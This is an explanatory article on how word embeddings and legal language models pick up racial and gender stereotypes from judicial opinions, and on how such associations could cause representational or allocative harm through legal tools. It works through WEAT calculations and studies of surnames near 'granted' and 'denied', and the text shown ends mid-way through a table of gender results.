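# Stereotyped associations in legal language models: when they could harm people through legal technology

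## How legal software represents text as vectors

Legal language models turn the text of court decisions, statutes and contracts into numbers, so that software can search, sort and compare documents by subject as well as by exact wording. The models represent each word or passage as a list of numbers, called a vector or embedding, and texts used in similar ways get similar vectors. A program learns these vectors from very large collections of existing text, so they reflect habits in how that text describes people as well as legal meaning. For instance, the vectors for women's names may lie closer to those for words about family than the vectors for men's names do, which researchers call a stereotyped association. Researchers have found such associations in vectors learned from news and web pages, and also in those learned from judicial opinions, the written reasons that judges give for their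 decisions.

Whether that matters depends on how lawyers and courts use the vectors. For example, a lawyer deciding whether to file a motion (a request for a judge's ruling) can use Litigation Analytics, part of the research service Westlaw, to look up how often a particular judge grants motions for summary judgment (a ruling without a trial). In the paper *Litigation Analytics*, Vacek, Song and colleagues (2019) describe how they extracted about 18 million motions and orders from 8 million federal dockets, the running logs that court clerks keep. The product's current guide, Thomson Reuters' *Use Litigation Analytics*, still lists success rates on motions to dismiss, and vLex's *Using Federal Analytics* describes a rival tool covering more than 220 kinds of motion.

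Many courts do not record who won in any structured form, so a tool that covers them has to find the outcome in free text. Matthews, Hudzina and Sepehr (2022), in *Gender and Racial Stereotype Detection in Legal Opinion Word Embeddings*, consider a hypothetical tool that uses word vectors to work out from thousands of opinions whether each motion succeeded. If the vectors carry racial bias, the tool might miss some of the motions that parties in a diverse district won. It would then underestimate the success rate there, and a lawyer might advise a client to settle when the motion was worth pursuing.

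The scenario is hypothetical. Vacek and colleagues describe using rules, a statistical classifier as a fallback, and manual review, but not word vectors. Matthews and colleagues did not examine a tool built on vectors, but they did find the association in the vectors themselves. They used the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), which compares how close two groups' words lie to two sets of attribute words. African American and Hispanic surnames lay closer to words like "denied" than European surnames did. If a tool's vectors link some surnames with losing, the tool could harm people through how it portrays their group, which researchers call representational harm, or by causing them to miss out on a resource or a favourable decision, which they call allocative harm.

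### From neighbouring words to numbers

Word2vec, which researchers at Google released in 2013, is the simplest place to see where the numbers come from. Its skip-gram version learns by guessing neighbours. The program gives every word in the vocabulary two vectors filled with random numbers, *v* for when the word is the current one and *u* for when it is somebody else's neighbour. It then moves through the text one word at a time and tries to predict the words nearby. *Exploring phrase-compositionality in skip-gram models* (2016) gives the probability of seeing neighbour *c* around word *w* as:

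P(c given w) = exp(u(c) · v(w)) / Σ exp(u(i) · v(w))

The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products, and the sum in the denominator runs over every word *i* in the vocabulary. Training gradually changes the vectors so that words that actually occur as neighbours get higher probabilities.

That sum takes a lot of computation when the vocabulary is large. *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality* (2013) introduced a shortcut called negative sampling. For each real pair of neighbours, the program draws a few random words, then raises the dot product for the real pair and lowers it for pairs made with the random words. After training, it normally keeps *v* and discards *u*. The procedure uses no information about meaning, and "plaintiff" and "petitioner" get similar vectors because similar words surround them.

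Matthews and colleagues ran this procedure on more than 12 million US opinions from 1,949 current and historic jurisdictions, the oldest dating from 1650. They represented each word with 300 numbers, used a ten-word window and ten random pairs for every real pair, and excluded words that occurred fewer than 30 times. They also treated set phrases such as *pro hac vice* as single units, since the separate Latin words don't convey the legal meaning. The result is a static embedding, in which each word has the same vector in every sentence.

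Software usually compares two vectors by their cosine similarity, which measures how closely their directions match, from -1 (opposite) to 1 (identical). It is the dot product of the vectors divided by the product of their lengths. For example, suppose that in two dimensions the vector for "granted" is (4, 3), and the vectors for two invented surnames, A and B, are (3, 4) and (0, 5). Each vector has length 5, which for "granted" is √(4² + 3²).

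- "granted" and surname A: (4 × 3 + 3 × 4) / (5 × 5) = 24/25 = 0.96
- "granted" and surname B: (4 × 0 + 3 × 5) / (5 × 5) = 15/25 = 0.60

Surname A lies closer to "granted". Doubling surname B's vector to (0, 10) does not change this result, because the comparison uses only the vectors' directions. The same arithmetic applies to vectors of 300 numbers, with more terms.

### Vectors for words in context and for whole passages

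A static embedding gives "Virginia" one vector, whether the word refers to a judge or a state. A contextual model gives the word a different vector in each sentence, computed from the words around it. BERT, the best-known model of this type, learns mainly by filling in words hidden during training. *LEGAL-BERT* (Chalkidis, Fergadiotis and colleagues, 2020) compares three ways of applying BERT to legal text: using it as it is, training it further on legal text, or training a new model from scratch on legal text alone.

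Developers also train these models on judicial opinions. *Attribution analysis of legal language as used by LLM* (2025) describes another model with nearly the same name, whose makers trained BERT for a further million steps on 3,446,187 US decisions. *Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* (Stammbach, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested several models, including one trained on even more text, 30 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of US case law.

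Text-embedding models give a whole passage a single vector. Developers usually make them by fine-tuning an existing model, which means training it further on a particular task or body of text. Premasiri and Ranasinghe (2026), in *UK-PRBENCH*, fine-tuned ten models on paragraphs from British judgments. The training moved a paragraph's vector closer to that of the paragraph it cited from an earlier case, and further from those of the earlier case's other paragraphs. The results varied widely. One model ranked the cited paragraph first for 29% of queries before fine-tuning and 54% afterwards, while another fell from 36% to 3%. Fine-tuning can evidently change the vectors a great deal, so stereotypes measured in a model beforehand may differ from those in the finished tool.

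### How a stereotype gets in

Matthews and colleagues quote a passage from the US Supreme Court's decision in *Bostock v. Clayton County* that uses Gerald Bostock's first name once and otherwise refers to him as "Mr. Bostock", "he" and "his". Discussion of a motion typically puts the party's surname, the type of motion and the ruling close together. If the surname and "denied" fall within a ten-word window, they become a training pair, and the program adjusts the surname's vector slightly to reflect this. One opinion makes almost no difference. But if, across thousands of opinions, surnames common in one group appear near "denied" more often than other surnames do, the vectors will reflect that difference. This will happen whether the judges were hostile, the cases were weak or the parties had no lawyer, because the training doesn't take the reason into account.

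Word vectors depend on who appears in the opinions and in what roles, as well as on how people are described. The collection that Matthews and colleagues used includes few tribal courts' opinions, and they could assemble only 46 Native American and Alaska Native surnames even after lowering the minimum from 300 opinions per name to 30. Opinions usually give a judge's full name and title, but women account for only 12.3% of historical appointments to the federal bench in the figures they cite, so a woman's given name seldom appears next to "Judge".

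Judges can also use different words for women and men in the same role. Akand, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity on the bench*, studied 2,530 Australian family court judgments from 2001 to 2021 in disputes over children. They selected passages about a parent's capacity, for example to care for a child, and separated the sentences that mention only a woman from those that mention only a man. A structural topic model then grouped words that tend to occur together and estimated how much of the text each topic took up, depending on the gender of the parent and of the judge. A topic about decision-making and care took up about 16 percentage points more of the text on women than of the text on men. A topic about income and child support took up at least 9 points more of the text on men. The researchers also discuss individual cases, including one where the court credited a father with being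 able to provide for his children "with the assistance of his present wife".

Those large gaps are weaker evidence than they first seem that judges treat mothers and fathers differently. The leading word of the care topic is "mother", and the leading word of the child support topic is "husband". A sentence counted as female because it contained "mother" was therefore already likely to be assigned to the care topic. The gaps are around one percentage point for topics whose leading words are not gendered, such as cross-examination and compliance with court orders.

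The study is better evidence about the text a model would learn from. In these judgments, "husband" tends to appear with income, pay, business and tax, and "mother" with capacity, need and provide. Skip-gram training learns from such pairings. Akand and colleagues trained no embeddings, so it is an inference that a model would pick up these associations. Their co-author Yanan Fan makes the same inference in a UNSW press release, *AI reveals gender bias in family courts*, saying that AI systems that draw on biased documents will perpetuate the bias. The researchers could not tell whether the language affected who won. The parents in these texts are also unusual, since the courts are the main route to an arrangement for only 3% of separated parents in Australia.

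Some associations in word vectors reflect real social trends, as *Word Embeddings Quantify 100 Years of Gender and Ethnic Stereotypes* (2017) found by comparing them with census data. A legal tool can also acquire stereotypes from non-legal text, so one built on a general-purpose model may well carry associations that do not appear in judges' writing. *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (2016) found that the gender leanings of occupation words agreed closely between vectors learned from news and vectors learned from web pages (a rank correlation of 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement).

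### Where the vectors sit in legal tools

Embeddings are in current use. In *The Massive Legal Embedding Benchmark (MLEB)*, Butler, Butler and Malec (2025) tested 21 embedding models on ten sets of legal documents from six jurisdictions. They scored each model out of 100 on how well it placed relevant texts among its top ten results. The best model, Kanon 2 Embedder, scored 86 and comes from Isaacus, the company that also built the benchmark. Models adapted to law tended to do well, but the evidence is mixed. In *CanLegalRAGBench*, Zhao, Taranukhin and colleagues (2026) found Kanon 2 slightly behind general-purpose models on Canadian case law, and in UK-PRBENCH a fine-tuned Legal-BERT did worse than fine-tuned ordinary BERT. Neither MLEB nor UK-PRBENCH breaks its scores down by the gender or race of the people in the documents. Nor do the two benchmarks cover word2vec-style vectors, so evidence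 about stereotypes in static embeddings of opinions comes from a different technology from the one they rank.

**Case search.** The software splits judgments into paragraphs and computes a vector for each in advance. It then computes a vector for each query, compares it with every stored vector by cosine similarity, and returns the closest paragraphs. Premasiri and Ranasinghe tested this on a benchmark built from 64,284 UK judgments. Without fine-tuning, the best models ranked the cited paragraph first for 40% of queries, and the strongest model overall ranked it in the top 50 for 81%. Stammbach and colleagues built a working version for New Jersey's public defenders, covering 2,896 past briefs. Text with a similar vector may not be legally relevant. In the New Jersey tool, a search for "reverse 404b", where the defence introduces evidence of another person's past acts, returned only material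 on the ordinary rule, which prosecutors use against defendants. Names and pronouns in a query also affect its vector, so a stereotype could affect the ranking. Keyword search is still used. In *When Rules Learn* (2026), a standard keyword method beat three embedding models at finding Chinese cases, while embeddings did better on Greek statutes in *GreekBarRetrieval* (2026).

**Outcome prediction.** A classifier trained on cases with known results takes the vectors from a document and computes the probability of a result, such as "granted" or "denied". Some tools only have to recognise an outcome that the document already states, while others forecast one that has not happened yet. The difference matters because the word "granted" in a document is strong evidence of the outcome, so a classifier gains little from using the surname. A forecasting tool has no such word to rely on.

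**Document triage.** In a large lawsuit, people can't read every document up front, so software ranks them. Typically, lawyers label a sample as relevant or not, and a classifier trained on the sample's vectors and labels scores the rest. Software can also score documents without labels by comparing each document's vector with that of a written description. MLEB includes a test of this sort, with descriptions of 45 types of contract clause and two examples of each type. People may not read a low-scoring document for a long time, if at all.

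In **retrieval-augmented generation**, a chatbot embeds the user's question, fetches the closest passages from a set of documents and gives them to a language model, which writes the answer. *Legal RAG Bench* (Butler and Butler, 2026) tested every combination of three embedding models and two language models on 100 questions about the criminal law of Victoria, Australia. Average correctness ranged from 74% to 94% depending on the embedding model, but changing the language model moved it by less than two points. Butler and Butler work for Isaacus, whose embedding model scored highest, and the two language models were unlikely to differ much because they were of similar strength. Still, it is hard to dispute that a language model can only draw on the passages it receives. Good retrieval does not guarantee a faithful answer, and Zhao and colleagues found that between 8% and 29% of the claims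 in generated answers had no support in the retrieved documents.

### Measuring the vectors and measuring the tool

An association score, also called an intrinsic measure, measures stereotype in the vectors or the model itself, before any application. The surname result from Matthews and colleagues is an example. An application measure, or extrinsic measure, records how a working tool's outputs or errors differ between groups. For the motion tool, it could compare the share of granted motions that the tool counts correctly when the party has a Hispanic surname with the share when the party has a European one. The vectors alone are not enough to make this comparison, which also requires the tool and a set of opinions that someone has read to determine who won.

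## Representational harm and allocative harm in legal tools

A tool can treat two groups differently without hurting anyone, so an application measure is evidence of harm only if someone can say who is worse off and how. The distinction between allocative and representational harm comes from *The Problem With Bias*, a 2017 conference paper by Solon Barocas, Kate Crawford, Aaron Shapiro and Hanna Wallach.

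The four researchers wanted to correct an imbalance in research on bias. On a Microsoft Research podcast in 2018, Crawford said they had gone through the computer science papers on bias and found that these dealt with economic losses, such as missing out on a job, bail or credit. An image search for "CEO" that returns mostly white men in suits doesn't directly deny anyone a job, so those papers didn't cover it. In a 2017 keynote reported in Gizmodo's *AI Professor Details Real-World Dangers of Algorithm Bias*, Crawford said representational harm occurs when systems "reinforce the subordination of some groups along the lines of identity", whether or not they also withhold something.

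According to the publisher Packt's summary of Crawford's slides, allocative harm happens at a particular moment and is easy to count, while representational harm works slowly on attitudes and beliefs and is hard to formalise or track. For instance, a legal-aid office's refusal has a date and a file number, but if years of slanted case summaries make family lawyers a little quicker to doubt fathers as carers, nobody can say exactly when that change happened.

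The contrast between representational and allocative harm is less clear in law. A client who settles for less because a tool understated the chance of winning has suffered an allocative harm, but the loss may come months after the lawyer used the tool, and the client will probably never learn of it. To count such losses, a researcher would have to know what the lawyer would have advised with an accurate estimate.

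To representational and allocative harm, researchers often add quality-of-service harm, where a tool works worse for one group than for another. Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring What Matters*, sorted 791 measures from 257 articles by which of five kinds of harm each one indicates, including quality-of-service harm. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, list quality-of-service harm beside the other two. Suresh and Guttag (2021), in *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm*, imagine a model that misses more heart attacks in women because its training data included too few female patients. Similarly, a legal tool trained on US opinions might handle Native American surnames badly because they rarely appear in those opinions, even if it has learned no stereotype about Native Americans.

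### What counts as representational harm

Researchers agree much less about representational harm than about the other two. Su Lin Blodgett's 2021 definition covers any system that represents some social groups less favourably than others, demeans them, or fails to recognise that they exist (erasure). Blodgett ties stereotyping to fixed, overgeneralised beliefs about a group, so a summariser that describes every mother as a carer, whatever the evidence, would be stereotyping. Demeaning involves dehumanising or offensive associations, or other threats to people's sense of security or dignity. A search box that completes the name of an ethnic group with the name of a crime would be demeaning. A tool that can only label spouses as one husband and one wife would erase same-sex couples.

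Corvi, Washington and colleagues (2025) quote these definitions in *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory*, but object that the field fails to distinguish what a system does from what happens as a result. They borrow a distinction from the philosophy of language. Someone who asks "Can you pass the salt?" utters words, makes a request by uttering them, and may get the salt as a result. Corvi and colleagues treat stereotyping, demeaning and erasing as acts, like the request, and the harm as an effect, like getting the salt. The effect they have in mind is that a harmful social hierarchy, which gives some groups more power, status or resources than others, becomes more entrenched.

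They also explain how language can entrench a hierarchy. It must first activate the hierarchy by mentioning it or one of its groups. It must then do something more, such as present the ranking as right, give a reason for it, encourage people to act on it, or deny that one of the groups exists. The sentence "Gay people may experience discrimination in their professional or social circles" only activates the hierarchy. This distinction matters for legal text because judgments often discuss discrimination. On this account, a summary that accurately reports why an employer dismissed a gay worker does no representational harm.

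Descriptions of one person are a harder case for Corvi and colleagues. They accept that "Women are terrible at math" stereotypes women, but they regard "Sally is terrible at math" as a harm of individual characterisation, because nothing in the sentence connects Sally's ability with being a woman. Judgments and their summaries are nearly always about individuals, so if a summariser calls one mother emotional, Corvi and colleagues would apparently not count it as stereotyping. But if, over thousands of cases, it calls mothers emotional twice as often as fathers whom the judges described in the same terms, that looks like stereotyping, even though no single summary proves it. Corvi and colleagues acknowledge that their framework deals with individual outputs and would need some adaptation to cover such patterns.

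Katzman, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms*, include patterns across outputs in their account of representational harm. They studied software that labels images, and one of the five measurement approaches they describe compares how often different groups receive each label, even when every label is correct. In their account, outputs do harm by affecting what people understand, believe and feel about a group, and so the group's standing in society. Because this harm affects all members of the group, they insist that it is not a harm to specific individuals.

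Chien and Danks (2024), in *Beyond Behaviorist Representational Harms*, define representational harm as changes in people's mental states, such as belief, attention and emotion, that may injure someone. An individual can suffer this harm. In their view, a stereotyped output is only a possible cause of it, and later hostile behaviour is only a symptom. They criticise other definitions for assuming that people accept the negative associations they meet, when people also reason critically and have experience of their own. This criticism has some force for lawyers, who routinely read one-sided accounts, though probably less for a lawyer skimming fifty summaries in a morning. *Representation Fidelity* (2026) focuses even more on the individual, comparing the data a system holds about a person with that person's self-description and treating a mismatch as a possible harm whatever group the person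 belongs to.

Surveys may not settle whether the victim is the person or the group. *Measuring Machine Learning Harms from Stereotypes Requires Understanding Who Is Harmed* (2024) reports a study that asked participants about their own discomfort and about harm to society. The two sets of answers were extremely correlated, so respondents may not have been distinguishing between the two. *Measuring Representational Harms in Image Captioning* (2022) points out a more basic difficulty, which is that stereotyping and the other types of representational harm are theoretical constructs, so researchers can only infer them from what they can observe.

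### The vector that nobody sees

Abbasi, Friedler and colleagues (2019) take the broadest view of harm in *Fairness in representation*. They hold that stereotypes are harmful whatever a machine-learning system later does with them, and they look for harm in how data represent people, before anyone trains a model to make decisions. If that is right, a vector for a Hispanic surname that lies too close to "denied" is already a harm before any legal tool uses it.

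The other accounts imply that a stereotyped association stored in a model's vectors is not itself a representational harm. A stored vector is not an output, so it cannot activate a hierarchy in Corvi and colleagues' sense. It also doesn't change anyone's beliefs, as Katzman and colleagues require, or anyone's state of mind, as Chien and Danks require. Katzman and colleagues do list inspecting a model's internal representations among their approaches to measurement, but they treat the results as a sign that the system may be using group membership improperly.

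Rismani and colleagues borrow their terms from safety engineering, where an attribute is a property that someone can observe, a hazard is an attribute outside its acceptable range, and harm is the bad experience people have once a system is in operation. By these definitions the skewed vector is a hazard, which seems the most useful description for someone judging a tool. On the widest view of harm, the opinions that produced the vector would presumably be harmful in the same way, and deleting the vector would hardly improve matters. Calling the vector a hazard still gives a developer a reason to fix it, since other people may download the model and build on it.

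Lawyers never see the vectors in their search tools, but the software uses them to compute the ranking that lawyers do see. A ranked list of cases contains no statement about any group, so it fits poorly with Corvi and colleagues' account of representational harm, though it can still leave one group with worse search results. They describe quality-of-service and allocative harms as ways of enacting a hierarchy, in which a system helps distribute resources or opportunities along the lines of that hierarchy. Quality-of-service harm usually occurs as soon as the output appears, while allocative harm may come later and depend on a human reviewer, as it would in most legal tools.

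An association can also be accurate and useful. Chien and Danks give the example of software that represents less-educated people as less creditworthy. This association may describe the economy fairly and may help in designing better policy. If a lender removed it, some people might get loans without the support they need. Likewise, a court deciding where to station duty lawyers needs data on which parties tend to lose when unrepresented.

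### Does a stereotype lead to a lost opportunity?

According to both Packt's summary and *A Broader View on Bias in Automated Decision-Making* (2018), Crawford's keynote claimed that representational harm, or the bias that produces it, lies at the root of all allocative harm. Crawford's main illustration was Latanya Sweeney's 2013 finding that searches for names that sound Black brought up advertisements for criminal background checks. Sweeney argued that employers who look up applicants might see the advertisements and discriminate, but this effect on hiring was not part of the finding.

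Abbasi and colleagues show how the step could work mathematically. They represent each person as a point *p*, whose coordinates are the person's features. Stereotyping pulls every member of one group towards a single member, the exemplar *c*, and leaves everybody else where they were:

p(α) = (1 − α)p + αc

α is the fraction of the distance that each group member's representation moves toward the exemplar, from 0 (no movement) to 1 (everyone in the group is represented as the exemplar). If a tool scores people by a weighted sum of their features, their scores move toward the exemplar's score by the same fraction. Suppose legal-aid software scores the merits of applications out of 100, the exemplar scores 20, and α is 0.25. An applicant from the stereotyped group who deserves 80 gets 0.75 × 80 + 0.25 × 20 = 65, and one who deserves 60 gets 50. If the office funds everyone above 55, the applicant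 who deserved 60 gets no lawyer. The strongest applicants lose the most points, but they may still score above the cutoff.

They also model how people exaggerate real differences between groups. The formula takes the ratio of each trait's frequency in the group to its frequency among everyone else, raises that ratio to a power ρ, and multiplies it by the trait's true frequency in the group. It then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. For example, if 20% of one group and 10% of everyone else have missed a court deadline, the perceived figure for the group is 36% with ρ = 1 and 56% with ρ = 2.

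The experiments used only synthetic data. In one, Abbasi and colleagues generated 2,000 invented people and used the one with the lowest outcome as the exemplar. The predictions for the stereotyped group fell in a straight line as α rose, but the choice of exemplar guaranteed that they would fall. In another experiment, the stereotype was that Asian applicants are good at maths. Strengthening it raised the number of Asian applicants selected for interview, while the number from the other group stayed the same. So a stereotype can bring its target more of a resource, even in a model built to show stereotypes causing allocative harm.

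The model does not determine how large α is in a real tool. One simple case suggests it may vary a lot. Some software represents a text by the average of its words' vectors. If a surname accounts for 5 of the 500 words in an application, swapping it for another surname moves the average by only 1% of the gap between the two names' vectors. In a ten-word search query that contains the surname once, the same swap moves the average by 10% of that gap. Contextual models do not simply average word vectors, so finding α for them requires a test.

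Each harm can also occur alone. Chien and Danks describe a person whom an algorithm wrongly labels a credit risk but still approves for a loan. The borrower gets the money, so there is no allocative harm, but the label may lower their opinion of themselves. Conversely, Suresh and Guttag list many ways a system can go wrong without a stereotype, including unrepresentative samples and labels that are less accurate for one group. For example, a legal-aid tool that can't read scanned forms would rank paper applicants lower. Those applicants might be mostly elderly, even though the tool doesn't portray elderly people in any way.

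Crawford's claim is therefore too strong if it means that every lost opportunity comes from a stereotype in the system, or that every such stereotype deprives somebody of an opportunity. It may be true in a looser, historical sense, since the samples and labels come from a society with hierarchies. But that doesn't help much in judging a particular tool, which requires evidence for each step from a stereotyped association in the model's vectors to harm to a client.

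### Five legal examples

The table sorts five situations by the harm they would involve and gives the main fact that someone would have to establish in each.

| Situation | Kind of harm | What someone would have to show |
|---|---|---|
| A case summary stresses a mother's emotions and a father's income | Representational | The judgment does not support the contrast, and the pattern recurs across summaries |
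| A search buries relevant precedents when the query mentions one group | Quality of service; allocative if a party loses something by it | The same query with another group's term ranks the precedents higher |
| A tool understates a success rate and a client settles cheaply | Allocative, by way of an error in the tool | The client would have held out for more with the correct rate |
| Software ranks a legal-aid applicant low | Allocative, if the ranking affects who gets help | The applicant would have ranked higher but for group membership |
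| A model that nobody uses contains a skewed vector | A hazard; representational harm only on the widest view | Nothing beyond the association score, because nobody has yet felt any effect |

The summary is the least straightforward case. The judgments may contain the contrast, as the Australian judgments studied by Akand and colleagues did, and a faithful summary would repeat some of it. Such a summary might still reinforce the stereotype, but then the complaint is mostly about the judgments, and a developer who removed the contrast from the summary would be misreporting the court.

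In the settlement example, the person who loses money need not belong to the stereotyped group. The understated rate covers the whole district, so a client called Smith will get the same bad advice as a client called Garcia. An audit that looked only at clients with Hispanic surnames would miss many of the people affected. Neither client used the tool. Ziems and colleagues call such people indirect stakeholders, and give the example of patients whose doctor takes notes with a language model. The other side in the lawsuit gains from the low settlement.

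*Algorithmic Harms and Algorithmic Wrongs* (Diberardino, Baleshta and Stark, 2024) follows the philosopher Joel Feinberg in treating a harm as a setback to someone's interests, usually compared with what would otherwise have happened, and a wrong as unjust treatment. If a legal-aid office can fund only half its applicants, the other half suffer a harm even if the ranking is fair. They also suffer a wrong if the ranking software marked them down for their surnames. Someone can also suffer a wrong without a harm. If the software marked an applicant down for her surname, but her case was so weak that the office would have refused her anyway, she is no worse off but still has good reason to complain.

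### A template for a testable allegation

Vague claims of bias are common even in the research literature. Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues surveyed 146 papers on bias in language technology for *Language (Technology) is Power* (2020) and found that the papers' motivations were often vague or inconsistent and lacked normative reasoning. They urged researchers to state which system behaviours are harmful, in what ways, to whom and why. Fairness measures also tend to assess the system rather than its effects on people. In Rismani and colleagues' collection, 87.5% of the fairness measures assessed a model or its output.

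For a legal tool, one sentence with five blanks will usually do: when the *tool* handles material about the *group*, its *output* leaves the *person affected* worse off than in the *comparison*. Here is how the motion tool would fill them:

- Group: parties with Hispanic surnames.
- Tool: software that reads opinions and counts how often each court grants a motion.
- Output: a success rate that is too low, because the software misses more of the granted motions when the party has a Hispanic surname.
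- Person affected: any client in the district whose lawyer relies on the rate.
- Comparison: the rate that human readers get from the same opinions, and the settlement the client would have reached with that rate.

The comparison has two parts because the allegation contains two claims. Human readers can check the first in a few weeks using a sample of opinions. Checking the second, which is about what a lawyer and client would have done, usually takes an experiment. It also helps to state in advance how large a difference would matter, since Rismani and colleagues found little documentation of the thresholds that should prompt a change to a system. For example, a difference of half a percentage point in a success rate will rarely change anyone's advice, but a difference of twenty points might.

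The same sentence works for an allegation of representational harm, but the person affected depends on which account of that harm the critic accepts. For the slanted summaries, it could be the mother who reads about herself, the lawyers whose view of mothers gradually shifts, or mothers in general. Each choice requires different evidence, so the critic has to pick one. With the unused model, the critic can name the group and perhaps an association score, but can't name the tool, the output or the person affected until somebody builds something with the model.

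## Measuring stereotyped associations in legal text

Researchers usually measure stereotypes in legal text with the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) or a similar test. WEAT adapts the Implicit Association Test, a psychological experiment that times people as they sort words into pairs of categories. People are quicker, for instance, to pair flowers with pleasant words and insects with unpleasant ones than the other way round. In *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2017) replaced the reaction times with cosine similarities between word vectors, so the test needs no participants.

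### The formula and a worked example

WEAT needs four lists of words. X and Y are the target words, which stand for two groups, such as two sets of surnames. A and B are the attribute words, such as words for granting and words for denying. Each target word *w* first gets a score for how much closer it lies to A than to B:

s(w, A, B) = mean of cos(w, a) over all a in A − mean of cos(w, b) over all b in B

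For example, a surname with an average cosine of 0.31 to the "grant" words and 0.25 to the "deny" words scores 0.06. The effect size then compares the two groups:

d = [mean of s(x, A, B) over X − mean of s(y, A, B) over Y] / standard deviation of s(w, A, B) over all words in X and Y

A positive d means that X leans towards A more than Y does. Suppose the two surnames in the first group score 0.06 and 0.02 on "grant minus deny", and the two in the second group score −0.01 and −0.03.

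- The group means are 0.04 and −0.02, so the gap between them is 0.06.
- The mean of all four scores is 0.01. The scores differ from it by 0.05, 0.01, −0.02 and −0.04, and the squares of those differences add up to 0.0046.
- Dividing by 3, which is one less than the number of words, and taking the square root gives a sample standard deviation of 0.039.
- d is 0.06 / 0.039, or about 1.5.

By the usual convention, where 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large, that is a huge effect. Yet the average cosines differ by only a few hundredths. If every score were a hundred times smaller, d would be exactly the same, because the gap and the spread would shrink together. So d measures how cleanly the two groups separate, and anyone who wants to know how far apart they are needs the gap as well. (Dividing by 4 instead of 3 would give a d of about 1.8. The published formula doesn't specify which to use,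 but the choice hardly matters for long lists.)

A large d can also come from a lucky choice of words, and the permutation test checks for that. It adds up the scores in each group and takes the difference:

S(X, Y, A, B) = Σ s(x, A, B) − Σ s(y, A, B)

It then pools the target words, divides them into two groups of equal size in every possible way, and finds how often a regrouping beats the real one:

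p = share of regroupings (Xᵢ, Yᵢ) for which S(Xᵢ, Yᵢ, A, B) > S(X, Y, A, B)

In the example, S is 0.08 − (−0.04) = 0.12. There are six ways to divide four surnames into two pairs, and none of the other five reaches 0.12. The strict formula therefore gives a p of 0, which is misleading for such short lists. Counting the real grouping too is safer and gives a p of one in six, or 0.17, so a d of 1.5 from four surnames is weak evidence. With eight names in each group, there are 12,870 groupings, so a clean separation is much stronger evidence.

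Caliskan and colleagues ran the test on ready-made GloVe vectors learned from 840 billion tokens of web text. They reproduced every human association they tested, including European American names with pleasant words and men's names with careers. *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*, an earlier draft by Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan (2016), explains two of the safeguards. They used groups of words because most single words have several meanings, and they took every list from an existing psychological study instead of inventing their own. They had to drop some African American names that were too rare in the web text, and they deleted an equal number of European American names at random to keep the lists the same length.

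They also warn against reading the results like those of a human experiment, because the "subjects" are words, not people. The p-value reflects the choice of words and doesn't measure how much the writers of the text differed from each other. Not every association is a stereotype in the sense of a false belief, either. In a related test of 50 occupation words, how strongly each word was associated with women correlated at 0.90 with the actual percentage of women in that occupation.

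### The first tests on judicial opinions

Rice, Rhodes and Nteta (2019), in *Racial bias in legal language*, applied the approach to more than a million opinions from US state and federal appellate courts. They computed vectors for the roughly 400,000 most common words and found that African American names were more closely associated with unpleasant or negative words, and European American names with pleasant or positive ones. They describe the evidence as strong and consistent across their analyses. Appellate opinions cover only cases that were appealed, so the result may not extend to the orders and dockets that a motion tool processes.

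Jinturkar (2023), in *Racial Bias Trends in the Text of US Legal Opinions*, found the same pattern in nearly all regions and periods, using GloVe vectors from over 6 million US cases decided between 1860 and 2009. The study found no evidence that bias was greater before 1950, or that the association had changed more in the Northeast than in the South.

Matthews and colleagues used a collection about ten times the size of the one that Rice and colleagues used. They began by running some of the original tests, with the original word lists, on their own vectors:

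| Test | d, web text | d, judicial opinions |
|---|---|---|
| Flowers and insects, pleasant or unpleasant | 1.50 | 0.97 |
| Musical instruments and weapons, pleasant or unpleasant | 1.53 | 1.55 |
| European American and African American names, pleasant or unpleasant | 1.41 | 0.88 |
| Male and female names, career or family | 1.81 | 1.75 |

The first two rows are controls. Prejudice against insects is harmless, but failing to detect it would have cast doubt on the other results. The web vectors came from a different training method as well as different text, so the lower score for names does not show that judges' writing is less biased than the web.

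### Why legal text needs its own word lists

The original lists identify people by first name, which judicial opinions such as *Bostock* seldom use. A test limited to first names would therefore miss associations in the vectors that a legal tool uses most often. The original attribute words, such as "filth", "vomit" and "rainbow", also fit legal text badly. They work well for getting fast reactions from volunteers, but judges rarely use such words to express approval or disapproval.

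Matthews and colleagues took surnames from the 2010 US census, which estimates the racial make-up of the people with each name. They sampled names whose bearers had a probability of over 90% of belonging to one group. This favours names rarely shared between groups, such as Okafor and Broadnax on the African American list, and leaves out many of the most common surnames.

Some surnames are also places, companies or ordinary words, so the researchers used three filters. They kept only capitalised forms, treated phrases such as "State of Washington" as single units, and finally removed the 20% of candidates whose vectors lay furthest from the average for all the census surnames. They assumed that a word used mostly as a name should lie near other names. After filtering, the African American list still contains "Lately", "Outing" and "Expose".

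They aimed for 200 surnames per group, each appearing in at least 300 opinions. They reached 200 for Hispanic and for Asian and Pacific Islander names but only 164 for African American names. In each comparison, they cut the longer list to the length of the shorter one.

For gender, they used two new lists. One has ten male and ten female terms, including "he", "himself", "man" and their female counterparts. The other has first names from a database of judges' biographies, limited to names that belong to one gender at least 90% of the time.

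The researchers also built new attribute lists. For "positive legal" and "negative legal", they started with ten seed words each, such as "faithful" and "wise" for the positive list and "erroneous" and "untenable" for the negative. They added up the vectors of the positive seeds, subtracted those of the negative seeds, and collected the words whose vectors were closest in direction to the result. They reversed the subtraction to get the negative list. They then removed words with an obvious gender, such as "gentlemanly". The positive list mostly describes people ("cheerful", "punctual", "thrifty"), while the negative one mostly describes arguments ("meritless", "untimely", "unsupported"). They expanded the career and family lists in the same way.

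They wrote the "grant" and "deny" lists by hand. The first contains four forms each of "grant", "accept", "affirm", "approve" and "sustain". The second does the same for "deny", "decline", "vacate" and "overrule", with "decline" printed twice. These lists are the most relevant to the harm alleged against the motion tool, because such a tool would search for these words.

### Gender results

In the table, a positive number means that the male words lean further towards the first attribute than the female words do.

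| Group words | Pleasant or unpleasant | Positive or negative legal | Grant or deny |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male and female terms | −0.197 | 0.089 | 0.457 |
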